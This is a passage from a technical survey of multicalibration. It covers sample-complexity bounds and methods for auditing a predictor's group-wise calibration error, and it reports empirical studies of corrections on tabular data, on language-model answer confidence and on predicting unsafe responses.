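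Rounding can affect calibration because cases rounded down to 0.50 raise the outcome rate in that bin, while cases rounded up lower it. The algorithm places grid values closer together where scores are more common, so that these two effects nearly cancel. With m intervals, the remaining calibration error is about 1/m², compared with 1/m for ordinary rounding. Learning the detailed score adds an error of about √(m/n), besides the usual term for the groups. Setting m to about n^(1/5) makes the two errors equal, and the total is at most ε with about ε^(−5/2) labels. Within one group, scores may be spread differently along the grid, so the effects need not cancel, and the method therefore does not give multicalibration with this few labels.

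The matching lower bound again uses a population in which the known rates rise from one kind of case to the next and each kind has a hidden offset. Isaac Gibbs and Ryan Tibshirani had used this population for fixed scores. Calibration, together with a single auditor whose weight increases steadily as the known rates rise, forces scores to lie within about √ε of those rates. This is close enough to tell apart about 1/√ε kinds, compared with 1/ε in the multicalibration proof. Each kind again needs about 1/ε² labels, so the total is about ε^(−5/2).

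Fixed scores need more labels because the groups can separate more kinds. In the lower bound for fixed scores, multiaccuracy keeps each kind's average score close to its known rate. When scores are fixed, most kinds have a score that no other kind shares, so each of those kinds forms its own bin, and calibration there reveals its hidden offset. A random predictor can have the same average scores while mixing several kinds in every bin. With (log |G|)^(1/3) · ε^(−2/3) kinds, this argument gives the number of labels that the table lists for fixed scores.

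This differs from multicalibration, where fixed scores need no more labels than random ones, up to logarithmic factors. The difference disappears as the family grows, and the last three rows of the table have the same rate once log |G| reaches about 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, log |G| for the 3.7 million conjunctions is 15, not far below 1/ε = 20, which is why a provider that insists on fixed scores would save so little there.

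The method for fixed scores is also impractical so far, because a direct implementation can take exponential time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model, found the method's construction in a run of about 24 hours, and the researchers then verified the proof. For a constant number of yes-or-no groups, estimating the rate of each membership pattern is simpler and needs only on the order of ε⁻² examples.

### Good decisions need less than calibrated scores

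Calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for omniprediction, which lets teams with different loss functions base their decisions on the same scores. Noarov and Roth use a weaker condition that is also enough, combining calibration at thresholds with multiaccuracy for auditors derived from the losses and rival rules. Calibration at thresholds requires that, for any threshold t, the errors of all cases with scores on one side of t nearly cancel. Errors at different scores may offset each other, which ordinary calibration does not allow.

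The condition suits decisions such as "review every request with a score above 0.10", which depend only on which side of the threshold a score lies. Checking about 1/ε thresholds is enough, instead of 2^(1/ε) sign patterns, so the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds. If C is a finite class that closely approximates the derived auditors, the condition requires (log |C| + log(1/ε))/ε² labels.

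For panprediction, the group-by-group version, earlier work had achieved a rate of ε⁻² with random scores but only ε⁻³ with fixed ones. Noarov and Roth obtain ε⁻² with fixed scores too. A provider whose teams need sound review decisions can therefore use a number of examples that grows as ε⁻² rather than ε⁻³, but the guarantee doesn't cover forecasts of the number of harmful requests in every score bin.

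### Other error measures mostly change the units

The multicalibration error can also average the p-th power of each bin's bias, with p = 1 giving the summed error and p = 2 the squared error. For p between 1 and 2, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that the number of labels required is about ε^(−3/p). The squared error therefore needs only about ε^(−3/2) labels, but this doesn't reduce the number needed to guarantee a given summed error. To guarantee a summed error of 0.05, the squared error must be at most 0.0025, and 0.0025^(−3/2) is again 8,000. For p above 2, the best known method needs about ε^(−(p+1)/p) labels, and it is not known whether fewer would suffice.

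### Predicting in sequence, or predicting more than a rate

All these sample sizes assume that labelled cases are random draws from one population. In the online setting, the learner must score T cases in order, and an adversary may choose them. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error must then grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This is an average of T^(−1/3) per case, so reaching an average error of ε takes about ε⁻³ cases, the same exponent as for random draws.

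Unlike in the staircase, the learner here can work out each case's true rate from its features. Suppose there are 8,000 cases and 20 true rates, each shared by 400 cases. Even if the learner always predicts the true rate, the number of positive outcomes at each score will differ from its expected value by about √400 = 20, ignoring constants. Over 20 scores these misses add up to 400, or 0.05 per case. The learner might reduce this total by giving deliberately wrong scores that offset earlier misses, but the groups are chosen to expose such scores. If membership may depend on the score, three groups are enough: cases scored well above their true rate, well below it, and close to it. If membership depends only on the case's features, the proof needs about (log T)³ groups. With a constant number of such groups, multicalibration error grows at the same rate as overall calibration error, which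 is known to grow slightly more slowly than T^(2/3).

A predictor also needs more labels if it has to report several linked properties of an outcome, such as the mean and variance of the damage from an incident. Variance cannot always be calibrated on its own. If one kind of incident always causes damage of 1 and another always causes damage of 2, each has zero variance, but an equal mix of the two has a variance of 1/4. A predictor that reports only variance therefore cannot be right for both kinds separately and for the two combined. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that predicting k linked properties together takes about ε^(−(k+2)) labels when k is at least 2. The hard population now has about (1/ε)ᵏ kinds of case, and each still needs about 1/ε² labels. At ε = 0.05, this gives 160,000 labels for a mean and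 its average absolute deviation, and 3.2 million for a mean, variance and skewness. A yes-or-no outcome does not need these extra labels, because its probability determines the rest of its distribution.

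## Checking a finished predictor

An evaluator, such as a regulator, a customer or another team at the provider, receives a finished predictor and a labelled sample and has to estimate how large the predictor's errors are. The sample's labels must not have been used to build the predictor, because training partly fits the scores to chance patterns in the labels it uses.

### Checking one cell at a time

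The simplest audit compares the score with the observed rate in every cell. Suppose there are 100 groups and 10 bins, each with a single score, which makes 1,000 cells. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an observed rate lands far from the true one. In a cell with n labelled examples,

Pr(|observed rate − true rate| > t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For a single cell, 738 examples are enough to be within 0.05 with 95% confidence. To cover all 1,000 cells at once, the evaluator can use a union bound: the chance that at least one cell is off is at most the sum of the separate chances. Each cell may then fail with a probability of only 0.05/1,000, which takes

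n = ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,100

examples in every cell. Checking a thousand cells therefore takes less than three times as many examples per cell as checking one. The real cost lies in filling the small cells. If the labelled requests are a random sample of traffic, a cell with 0.1% of requests receives 2,100 of them only after people have labelled about 2.1 million.

An evaluator who can choose which requests to label can do much better by drawing them from the cells that are short of labels, since a request's groups and score are known before anyone reads it. Each label also counts towards every group that contains the request.

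Hoeffding's inequality holds for any rate, so it requires more examples than necessary when the rate is low. With a true rate of 0.10, the normal approximation gives about 600 examples per cell instead of 2,100. However, a margin of error of 0.05 is too wide for such a cell because it is half the true rate, and cells with almost no harmful cases need other methods.

### Why measured error is too high

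Most audits have far fewer labels than this, and chance then produces errors where there are none. Take a cell with 50 examples, a score of 0.10 and a true rate of exactly 0.10. On average 5 of the 50 are harmful, but a sample with 3 or 8 would be unremarkable. The average size of the gap between score and observed rate is about

√(2r(1 − r)/(πn)) = √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / (50π)) ≈ 0.034

so this perfectly calibrated cell shows 3.4 points of error on average. The multicalibration error adds up absolute values, which means that chance overestimates in some bins can't cancel chance underestimates in others. A perfectly calibrated group with ten such cells would also have an average measured error of 3.4 points among its members. If there were 100 separate groups like it, the worst would typically show more than 5 points.

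Wide bins have the opposite effect. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that pooling different scores in a bin can only lower the measured calibration error, because overestimates and underestimates inside the bin offset each other. When they tested an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with more bins. If scores vary continuously, then for any fixed set of bins there is a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. The evaluator avoids this problem if the predictor outputs only a limited number of scores, as the patching loop's predictor does.

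### Correcting for chance

The bias is easiest to remove from the squared error. In a cell with n examples, chance adds r(1 − r)/n to the squared gap on average. The evaluator can estimate this amount from the observed rate ŷ and subtract it, which for a score s gives

(s − ŷ)² − ŷ(1 − ŷ)/(n − 1)

Suppose 8 of the 50 requests in a cell with a score of 0.10 are harmful. The squared gap is 0.06² = 0.0036 and the correction is 0.16 × 0.84/49 ≈ 0.0027, so chance alone would add about three quarters of the apparent error. Subtracting the correction can give a negative result for one cell, but the estimate is right on average. Weather researchers introduced this debiased estimate, and Kumar and colleagues show that it also needs fewer labels. To estimate the squared error to within 50%, the uncorrected estimate needs a number of labels proportional to the number of scores B, while the debiased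 one needs a number proportional to √B. With 100 scores, the debiased estimate therefore needs about a tenth as many labels.

No such formula exists for absolute gaps, and Kumar and colleagues offer only a heuristic correction, which did well in their experiments. A common general method is the bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly resamples the labelled data and measures the error again. Resampling adds further random variation, and the resulting rise in measured error estimates how much the original sampling added. Subtracting this rise corrects too little when the true error is near zero. In the calibrated cell with 50 examples, a measured gap of 3.4 points rises to about 4.4 under resampling. Subtracting the rise of 1.0 leaves 2.4 points, although the true gap is zero.

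An evaluator can instead test whether the worst group's measured error is larger than calibrated scores would produce by chance. The evaluator keeps the scores, simulates each outcome using its score as the probability, and computes the error of the worst group. After repeating this 1,000 times, the evaluator compares the real error with the 95th percentile of the simulated errors. Each simulation repeats the search for the worst group, so the comparison accounts for the number of groups.

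The choice of error measure still matters. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops a calibration test, gives an example in which the uncorrected squared error is lower on average for a miscalibrated predictor than for a calibrated one. This can happen in a cell with two examples and a score of 0.30. If the true rate is 0.30, the squared gap between the score and the observed rate averages 0.21/2 = 0.105. If the true rate is 0.20, it averages 0.01 + 0.16/2 = 0.090, because outcomes vary less at the lower rate. The debiased versions average 0 and 0.01, so the calibrated score correctly has the lower error.

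Small samples also make such tests weak. An evaluator might flag a cell with 50 examples and a score of 0.10 if 10 or more of the examples are harmful, which happens about 2.5% of the time when the score is right. If the true rate is 0.15, the evaluator flags the cell only 21% of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the score is right unless the sample was large enough to reveal an error that matters.

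### Comparing groups of different sizes

Because chance has more effect in small groups, the group with the largest measured error is often just a small one. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, address this by dividing each group's error by the amount of noise to expect in it. They use an error measure without bins. Order the group's cases by score, keep a running total of outcomes minus scores, and take the difference between its highest and lowest points, divided by the number of cases. This equals the largest total error over any interval of scores. If the scores are calibrated, the running total is a random walk, and the standard deviation of its final value, again divided by the number of cases n, is

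σ = √(Σ s(1 − s)) / n

where the sum runs over the scores in the group. A calibrated group's error averages at most about 1.6σ.

They tested the measure on a survey of 134,094 Californian households, predicting which ones had a tablet computer, with up to 1,000 groups of at least 10 households each. Ordinary recalibration reduced the error over all households from 0.057 to 0.0037, below the 0.0045 expected from chance. But the largest error in any group rose from 0.41 to 0.53, where chance alone would give about 0.2 in those groups. When errors were divided by σ and rescaled to the whole population, the worst group's error fell from 0.057 to 0.017.

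Dividing by noise can also change which group looks worst. An earlier section compared a group with 20% of requests and scores off by 10 points with a group that had 0.5% of requests and scores off by 50 points. By summed error, the large group was eight times worse. With 10,000 labels, the large group has about 2,000 cases, half scored 0.05 and half 0.15, so σ ≈ 0.0066. Its scores are too low at 0.05 and too high at 0.15, so the largest total over any interval comes from just one of the two scores. Only half the cases have that score, so the total is half of 0.10, or 0.05, which is about 8σ. The small group has about 50 cases, all scored 0.05, so σ ≈ 0.031. Its error of 0.50 is about 16σ, which makes the small group worse by this measure. In general, a small group still needs a larger error to stand out, and Guy and colleagues note that their measure tends to reflect the whole population's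 miscalibration first and that of smaller groups only once the overall miscalibration has improved.

### A guarantee that covers the choice of predictor

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator checks one predictor, chosen without the audit sample. Providers often use the same sample to compare several predictors and keep the best, which favours predictors that happened to do well on it. A uniform-convergence bound gives a sample size at which measured and true errors are close for every predictor in a class at once. The bound of Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, for a finite class is

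number of labels ≥ 8/(ε²γψ) · ln(8|Γ||H|/(δλ))

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Largest difference between the measured and true gap in a cell | 0.05 |
| δ | Chance that the guarantee fails | 0.05 |
| γ | Smallest share of all cases for a group to count | 0.01 |
| ψ | Smallest share of a group's cases for a bin to count | 0.1 |
| λ | Width of a bin | 0.1 |
| \|Γ\| | Number of groups | 100 |
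| \|H\| | Number of predictors in the class | 1 |

Here ε is the gap in a single cell, not the multicalibration error. With the values in the table, the logarithm is ln(160,000) ≈ 12 and the factor in front is 3.2 million, so the bound requires about 38 million labels. The cell-by-cell calculation gave 2.1 million labels for the smallest cell that counts, which has γψ = 0.1% of cases. The proof's constants account for most of the difference.

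The number of predictors affects how many labels are required much less than the size of the cells does. Choosing among a million predictors instead of checking one raises the requirement from 38 million labels to 83 million. But if the provider audits the patching loop on the labels that guided it, the class has to contain every predictor that the loop could have produced. The earlier count of 10¹⁶⁰⁴ predictors would raise the bound to about 12 billion labels, far more than an audit on independent labels would need.

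No analysis of a random sample can avoid the factor 1/(ε²γψ) in the number of labels needed. Shabat and colleagues prove this with a single predictor that gives one score to a share γψ of the population. Measuring its error there is as hard as detecting a small bias in a coin, which takes about 1/ε² tosses, and only a share γψ of the labels come from that part of the population. For infinite classes of predictors, their upper bound contains 1/ψ² instead of 1/ψ, so it requires even more labels when bins are small.

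With a guarantee of this kind, the evaluator can use the measured error to bound the true error. If no cell that counts is off by more than 0.03 in the sample, none is off by more than 0.08 in the population. The guarantee does not establish whether the errors are small.

### When checking is harder than learning

A computer can check 100 groups one at a time by adding up each group's absolute biases. When there are too many groups to list, the evaluator has to search for the worst one with an ERM oracle, a routine that finds the group that best fits weighted data. Okoroafor determined how many labels and oracle calls are enough to estimate a predictor's error to within ε. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors from the label counts. Its examples use m = 20 scores, a class of groups with VC dimension d = 51, and ε = 0.05.

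| Quantity to estimate | Labels | Example | Oracle calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap error | md/ε² | 408,000 | 2m | 40 |
| Multicalibration error | (d + m)/ε² | 28,400 | 2ᵐ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration error, to within a factor of √m | d/ε² | 20,400 | Fewer than 4m | Fewer than 80 |

Estimating the swap error takes more labels because the worst group can differ from score to score, and with more combinations of groups, one is more likely to show a large error by chance. The swap error is still simple to compute. For each score, one oracle call finds the group with the largest overestimate and another finds the group with the largest underestimate.

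The multicalibration error uses the same group at every score, and the predictor may overestimate risk for that group at some scores and underestimate it at others. The oracle can find the best group only after the evaluator has guessed the direction of the error at every score, so a full search must try all 2ᵐ combinations of directions.

The method in the last row uses fewer oracle calls because it tries only the Hadamard patterns from Okoroafor's learning algorithm, but it can miss much of the error. Even if the estimate is zero, the true error could be as high as √20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.22. To lower that limit to 0.05, the evaluator would have to reduce ε by a factor of √20, which requires 20 times as many labels, or 408,000 again.

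Okoroafor proves that estimating the multicalibration error very closely is NP-hard in general, using a problem called MAX-CUT. Imagine a network of points joined by lines. The task is to divide the points into two sides so that as many lines as possible run from one side to the other. Finding the best division is NP-hard, and so is getting within a certain constant factor of it. The proof turns any network into an audit:

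1. Each point becomes a score, and each line becomes three kinds of case.
2. Guessing that a score is too high puts its point on one side, and guessing that it is too low puts it on the other.
3. For any such division, the best group collects the lines that cross between the sides.

An evaluator who could quickly estimate every predictor's multicalibration error to within a small fixed percentage could solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. This holds even if the predictor is a fixed function and the oracle runs in linear time. The proof does not rule out a fast estimate that is less accurate than this but still better than a factor of √m.

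Yet Okoroafor's learning algorithm produces a multicalibrated predictor with polynomially many calls to the same oracle. This isn't a contradiction, because the algorithm never computes the error of the predictor it produces. It chooses every score itself, and the guarantee follows from how it chooses them. An evaluator must handle any predictor it is given, including one whose errors encode a hard network.

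For a large family, checking the swap error can partly help. The swap error is never smaller than the multicalibration error, so if it is low, the multicalibration error is low too. A high swap error is inconclusive, since in the earlier example with 100 rows of cases, the swap error was 0.17 but the multicalibration error was 0.0025. Checking the swap error might also require fewer labels, because Okoroafor's lower bound on the number needed is only about √(md)/ε², or 12,800 in the example, ignoring constants.

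### Errors that no sample can measure

A provider might prefer to know how much its scores would have to change to become multicalibrated. For ordinary calibration, this measure is the distance to calibration, the average change in score needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to many groups and find that the most natural version cannot be estimated from labelled cases.

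In one example, three kinds of case are equally common and all have a score of 0.5. Their true rates are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + α. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third.

If α is zero, the outcome occurs at a rate of 0.5 in both groups. The scores are multicalibrated, so the distance is zero.

If α is even slightly above zero, the rate in the second group is 0.5 + α/2. To be calibrated on a group, a predictor must either give both kinds in it the group's average rate or give each kind its true rate. The two groups share the second kind, which can't score both 0.5 and 0.5 + α/2, so the only multicalibrated predictor gives all three kinds their true rates. The distance jumps from zero to more than 0.3.

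No finite sample can rule out a tiny α, so an evaluator cannot tell whether the distance is zero or 0.3. The summed error, by contrast, is only α/3 in the second group. It changes only slightly when the true rates change slightly, so an evaluator can estimate it from samples. Derhake and colleagues find that the distances to low-degree multicalibration and calibrated multiaccuracy jump in a similar way, so switching to either of these weaker requirements does not solve the problem.

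They consider two replacements. The first computes the distance to calibration separately in each group, multiplies it by the group's share of cases, and takes the largest result. This measure changes smoothly with the true rates, but a small value does not mean that a multicalibrated predictor is nearby. With α = 0.1 in the example, raising the second group's scores from 0.50 to 0.55 would calibrate that group, so the measure is 2/3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03. But the nearest predictor calibrated in both groups is 0.33 away.

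The second replacement removes the jumps by taking the largest distance that arises when the true rates change by an arbitrarily small amount. Derhake and colleagues prove that, if the groups cover all cases, this largest distance equals the distance to a predictor that is multicalibrated on the groups and all their intersections. An evaluator can therefore calculate the distance to calibration for each pattern of group membership and add up the results, weighting each by the pattern's share of cases. In the example, each kind of case has its own pattern, and the distance is 0.3 when α is zero.

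With k groups there can be on the order of 2ᵏ patterns of group membership, and most may never occur twice in the sample. Suppose the predictor gives every case a score of 0.5. In one population, the true rate is 0.5 for every pattern. In a second population, it is 1 for half the patterns and 0 for the rest. The labels look like coin tosses in both populations until some pattern repeats, which takes about 2^(k/2) labels, or around a million for 40 groups. The method is realistic only if there are few patterns and each is reasonably common.

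### Searching for a badly predicted group without a list

All these audits require the evaluator to supply a family of groups. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, instead test whether any badly predicted group exists, and use machine-learning models to search for it. They test for strong calibration, which requires every case's score to be within a tolerance of its true rate given the features. This is stricter than multicalibration. A coarse score that is right for every listed group can still fail this test, and should, if some cases are much riskier, given their features, than others with the same score.

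To look for scores that are too low, the basic version works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled sample into two parts. On the first part, train several models to predict each case's residual, meaning its outcome minus its score.
2. For each model, order the cases in the second part by predicted residual, from highest to lowest.
3. Go down the list and keep a running total of outcome minus score minus tolerance, with each term multiplied by the predicted residual. Stop when the predicted residuals are no longer positive, and note the highest point.
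4. Take the highest point across all the models as the test statistic.
5. Draw artificial outcomes for the second part with probability equal to score plus tolerance, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times, and report a problem if the real statistic exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

The running total makes the test sensitive to small groups. Suppose the second part has 1,000 requests with a score of 0.10, the tolerance is 0.05, and the true rate is 0.30 for 50 requests and 0.10 for the rest. This example omits the multiplication in step 3. If a model puts the 50 requests first, each adds 0.15 on average, and the total reaches about 7.5. If the true rates were at the edge of the tolerance, the total after 50 requests would have a standard deviation of about 2.5, so 7.5 is strong evidence of miscalibration. The other 950 requests each subtract 0.05 on average, so the total over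 the whole sample would be about −40, which would hide the group. The position of the peak also indicates how large the group is.

False alarms occur at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size and however poor the models are. If no true rate exceeds its score by more than the tolerance, the artificial outcomes in step 5 are positive at least as often as the real ones, so their peaks tend to be at least as high. Feng and colleagues mostly used a version with cross-validation, in which each case is used for both training and testing, but never at the same time. The theoretical guarantee for that version holds only in large samples, though in a simulation its false alarm rate stayed within the 10% target with as few as 100 cases.

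In simulations with ten features, the test detected bad predictions more often than five existing kinds of test. Tests that grouped cases only by their score did worst. Adding more candidate models reduces the test's theoretical power only slightly, because the power depends on the logarithm of their number.

They also audited two models trained on real data, with a tolerance of 0.05. One predicted which patients of a San Francisco hospital would return unexpectedly within 30 days, and the other predicted whether online comments were toxic. The audits used samples of 2,000 to 8,000 patients and 2,000 to 6,000 comments, far fewer than the millions of labels in the general bound. They found that the hospital model overestimated risk, apparently in a small group, while the comment classifier underestimated toxicity much more widely. After the score itself, the most useful features for finding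 these errors were a patient's number of contacts with the hospital and whether a comment concerned Black identities.

The test needs fewer labels but provides less information. It establishes that a bad group exists, but gives only hints about which cases belong to it and no limit on the error elsewhere. A predictor can also pass because the models used in the test were unable to find the bad group. When Feng and colleagues audited a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, other random forests were poor at finding its errors because the predictor had already used most of the patterns that trees can detect. A form of logistic regression usually found them, so an evaluator should include models that work differently from the predictor.

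## What the corrections achieve on real data

Several studies have measured how wrong a model's scores are before correction and how much a correction improves them with the available labels, which worst-case bounds do not show. The data sets range from about ten thousand cases to three million. The results depend mainly on how well the original model fits and on whether the study also tested ordinary recalibration, which ignores groups.

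### When a well-fitted model needs no correction

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, made the first broad comparison. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two text data sets. For each data set they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60, each with more than 0.5% of the cases.

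They compared uncorrected models with three kinds of correction: the patching loop, the game methods of Haghtalab and colleagues, and ordinary recalibration. One form of ordinary recalibration is isotonic regression, which fits a single non-decreasing curve from scores to observed rates. They chose each algorithm's settings on validation data and then measured the calibration error of the worst group on test data. Their main measure was a version of the ECE that smooths over neighbouring scores instead of using bins. On MEPS, a US survey of medical spending with about 11,000 cases, the results were these:

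| Original model | No correction | Patching | Game methods | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

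The first three models were already fairly well calibrated, and neither multicalibration method improved their worst group by a statistically significant amount. The other three were poorly calibrated and improved a lot. For naive Bayes, isotonic regression produced most of the improvement without using groups.

Patching gives 0.104 and an accuracy of 83.5% in every row, presumably because the best settings reserved all the labelled data for patching and left none for training the original model. The neural network alone had an accuracy of 86.4%.

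The pattern was similar on most of the other tabular data. On three data sets, multicalibration reduced the worst-group error of good models by at most 0.01. The exception was HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, where the uncorrected models were less well calibrated and the reduction was 0.03 to 0.07. The gains elsewhere were probably small because the groups came from features that the models could already use. A model that minimizes its loss on those features has already removed many of the errors that patching would correct.

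Holding out data for the correction leaves less for training the original model. For neural networks on HMDA, the worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to multicalibration, but accuracy was highest when 10% did. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower at 40% than at 10%. Hansen and colleagues also tried using the same data for training and correction. This usually didn't help, and on a dataset of credit card clients it raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.1.

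Corrections helped more with images and text. Patching reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a model that detects cancer in tissue images. The experiment closest to content moderation used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify online comments as toxic. The groups included comments that mention Muslims or Black people. Patching, which corrects errors within these groups, reduced the worst-group error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression, which does not use the groups, reduced it to 0.032.

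### Confidence in a language model's answers

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply multicalibration to language-model confidence, in the same year. They asked four language models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. The score was the model's probability for "True" divided by its total probability for "True" and "False". Questions have no demographic fields, so they had to define groups from the text. They either clustered similar questions or had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics.

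The plain patching loop (IGHB) had a higher (worse) Brier score than histogram binning without groups on all six sets of questions. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, histogram binning reduced the score from 0.305 to 0.230, while the plain loop reduced it only to 0.252. The modified loop with larger cells and early stopping (IGLB) reached 0.225, and a logistic regression that corrects only each group's average reached 0.224. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from ordinary recalibration, and going from multiaccuracy to multicalibration did not measurably improve the score on this test.

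Using groups made more difference to calibration within topics. For questions about law, the average squared calibration error was 0.126 before correction, 0.048 after histogram binning and 0.009 after the modified loop. However, a two-parameter curve fitted to all questions reduced it to 0.010.

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) scored individual claims in biographies written by language models. Standard calibration worked well over all claims but performed poorly within groups defined by attributes of the person described, such as gender. Methods that took group membership into account improved calibration both within these groups and overall.

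### Groups drawn from the model's written reasoning

Topics are natural groups for a provider, but other groups may better predict a model's mistakes. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

They tested this with the language model Qwen3-8B on four sets of questions, predicting whether each answer was correct. The starting score was again the share of probability on "True". They built the two families of groups as follows:

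- For topics, they converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and had a statistical model find clusters. This gave 27 to 42 topic groups per data set. They overlap, and 38% of the MMLU questions fell into more than one.
- For reasoning, they wrote ten diagnostic questions, such as whether the text expresses uncertainty, treats two answers as plausible, or retracts an earlier claim. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, answered these questions from the reasoning text alone, without seeing the original question or the correct answer.

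One cell shows why the second family might help. Among computer-security questions in MMLU, a predictor corrected for topics gave 87 answers a confidence between 70% and 80%. Their average confidence was 76.1% and their accuracy 74.7%, so the cell looked well calibrated. But in 34 of these cases the reasoning treated several answers as plausible, and only 50% of those 34 were correct, compared with 91% of the other 53. Overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second had cancelled out within the topic, as in the earlier example with language and channel. Thirty-four is a small sample, but chance would typically move the observed rate by only eight or nine points.

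The Brier scores on held-out questions show how much each family contributed. Each data set had between 2,938 and 4,126 of these questions, and the corrected scores have standard errors of 0.003 to 0.004.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Histogram binning without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
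| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both families | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topic groups reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. On three of the four data sets, reasoning groups alone did better than topic groups alone and almost as well as both together. Histogram binning still accounts for 65% to 86% of the total improvement, depending on the data set.

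The plain patching loop did better than histogram binning on every data set here, but worse on every data set in the study by Detommaso and colleagues. The two studies differ in their models, groups and use of validation data, and neither isolates the cause of the opposite results.

The gain from reasoning groups persisted with the modified loop and with a much smaller labelling model. When Qwen3-4B answered the diagnostic questions, the gain was smaller but still present on all four data sets. Cruder groups, based on the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think", also helped. Adding them to topics reduced the MMLU score from 0.127 to 0.118 and required no extra calls to a language model.

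On MMLU, the squared calibration error averaged over topics was 0.106 without correction, 0.011 after histogram binning, 0.008 with topic groups and 0.010 with both families. Chance can explain much of the remaining error. An average topic has about 160 held-out questions, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor with scores spread evenly over ten bins would have an average measured error of about 10 × 0.165/160 ≈ 0.01. The last three figures are therefore not enough to determine which correction is best within topics.

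The result is clearer on PopQA, a set of short factual questions of which the model answered only 21% correctly. The average topic error was 0.041 after histogram binning, 0.032 with reasoning groups, 0.009 with topic groups and 0.012 with both. A provider that is accountable for particular topics would need to keep topic groups in the family, even when reasoning groups give nearly the same Brier score.

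### Predicting unsafe responses

Fedorova and colleagues ran one test on safety, using BeaverTails, a collection of user requests with responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They kept one response for each distinct request, which left 15,461 examples, and set aside 4,680 for evaluation. Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether each response was safe and then gave the starting score. They supplemented the ten diagnostic questions with five about safety reasoning, such as whether the text describes a concrete way the response could cause harm.

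| Correction | Brier score | Average topic error | Worst topic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 0.047 | 0.552 |
| Topic groups | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| Reasoning groups, 10 questions | 0.118 | 0.019 | 0.214 |
| Reasoning groups, 15 questions | 0.108 | 0.016 | 0.177 |
| Topics and 10 questions | 0.106 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Topics and 15 questions | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.106 |

Using topic groups together with all fifteen questions gave the best Brier score, but the worst topic had a larger squared error than with topic groups alone, 0.106 (standard error 0.023) instead of 0.068 (standard error 0.017). These errors correspond to typical gaps of about 33 and 26 percentage points between score and observed rate. The increase could be due to chance, but a provider could not assume from the better overall score that every topic had improved.

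The table has no row for recalibration without groups, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 0.166 to 0.107 required topics. On the question sets, most of the corresponding drop did not require them. The results also do not translate directly into a harmful-request rate, because the labels describe responses rather than requests, and a response can be safe because the model refused a harmful request.

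Fedorova and colleagues show that extra groups can make scores worse even when the true rates are known. In their example, three equally common inputs have true rates of 1, 0 and 0.6 and scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two inputs, patching corrects their scores to 1 and 0 and leaves the third at 0.2. If a group of all cases is added, the largest gain comes from the bin at 0.2, where the first and third inputs have an average true rate of 0.8. Patching moves both scores to 0.8, which is already the second input's score, and the loop stops because the remaining error is within the example's loose tolerance. The average squared distance from the true rates is then 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the extra group.

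### Using a correction on a different benchmark

All these tests drew the evaluation cases from the same source as the calibration cases. Fedorova and colleagues also fitted each correction on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to another, in all twelve possible directions. The language model and its starting score stayed the same. These are the Brier scores for seven of the directions:

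| Fitted on → used on | No correction | Histogram binning | Topics | Reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU → MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| MMLU → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| MMLU-Pro → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |
| PopQA → MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
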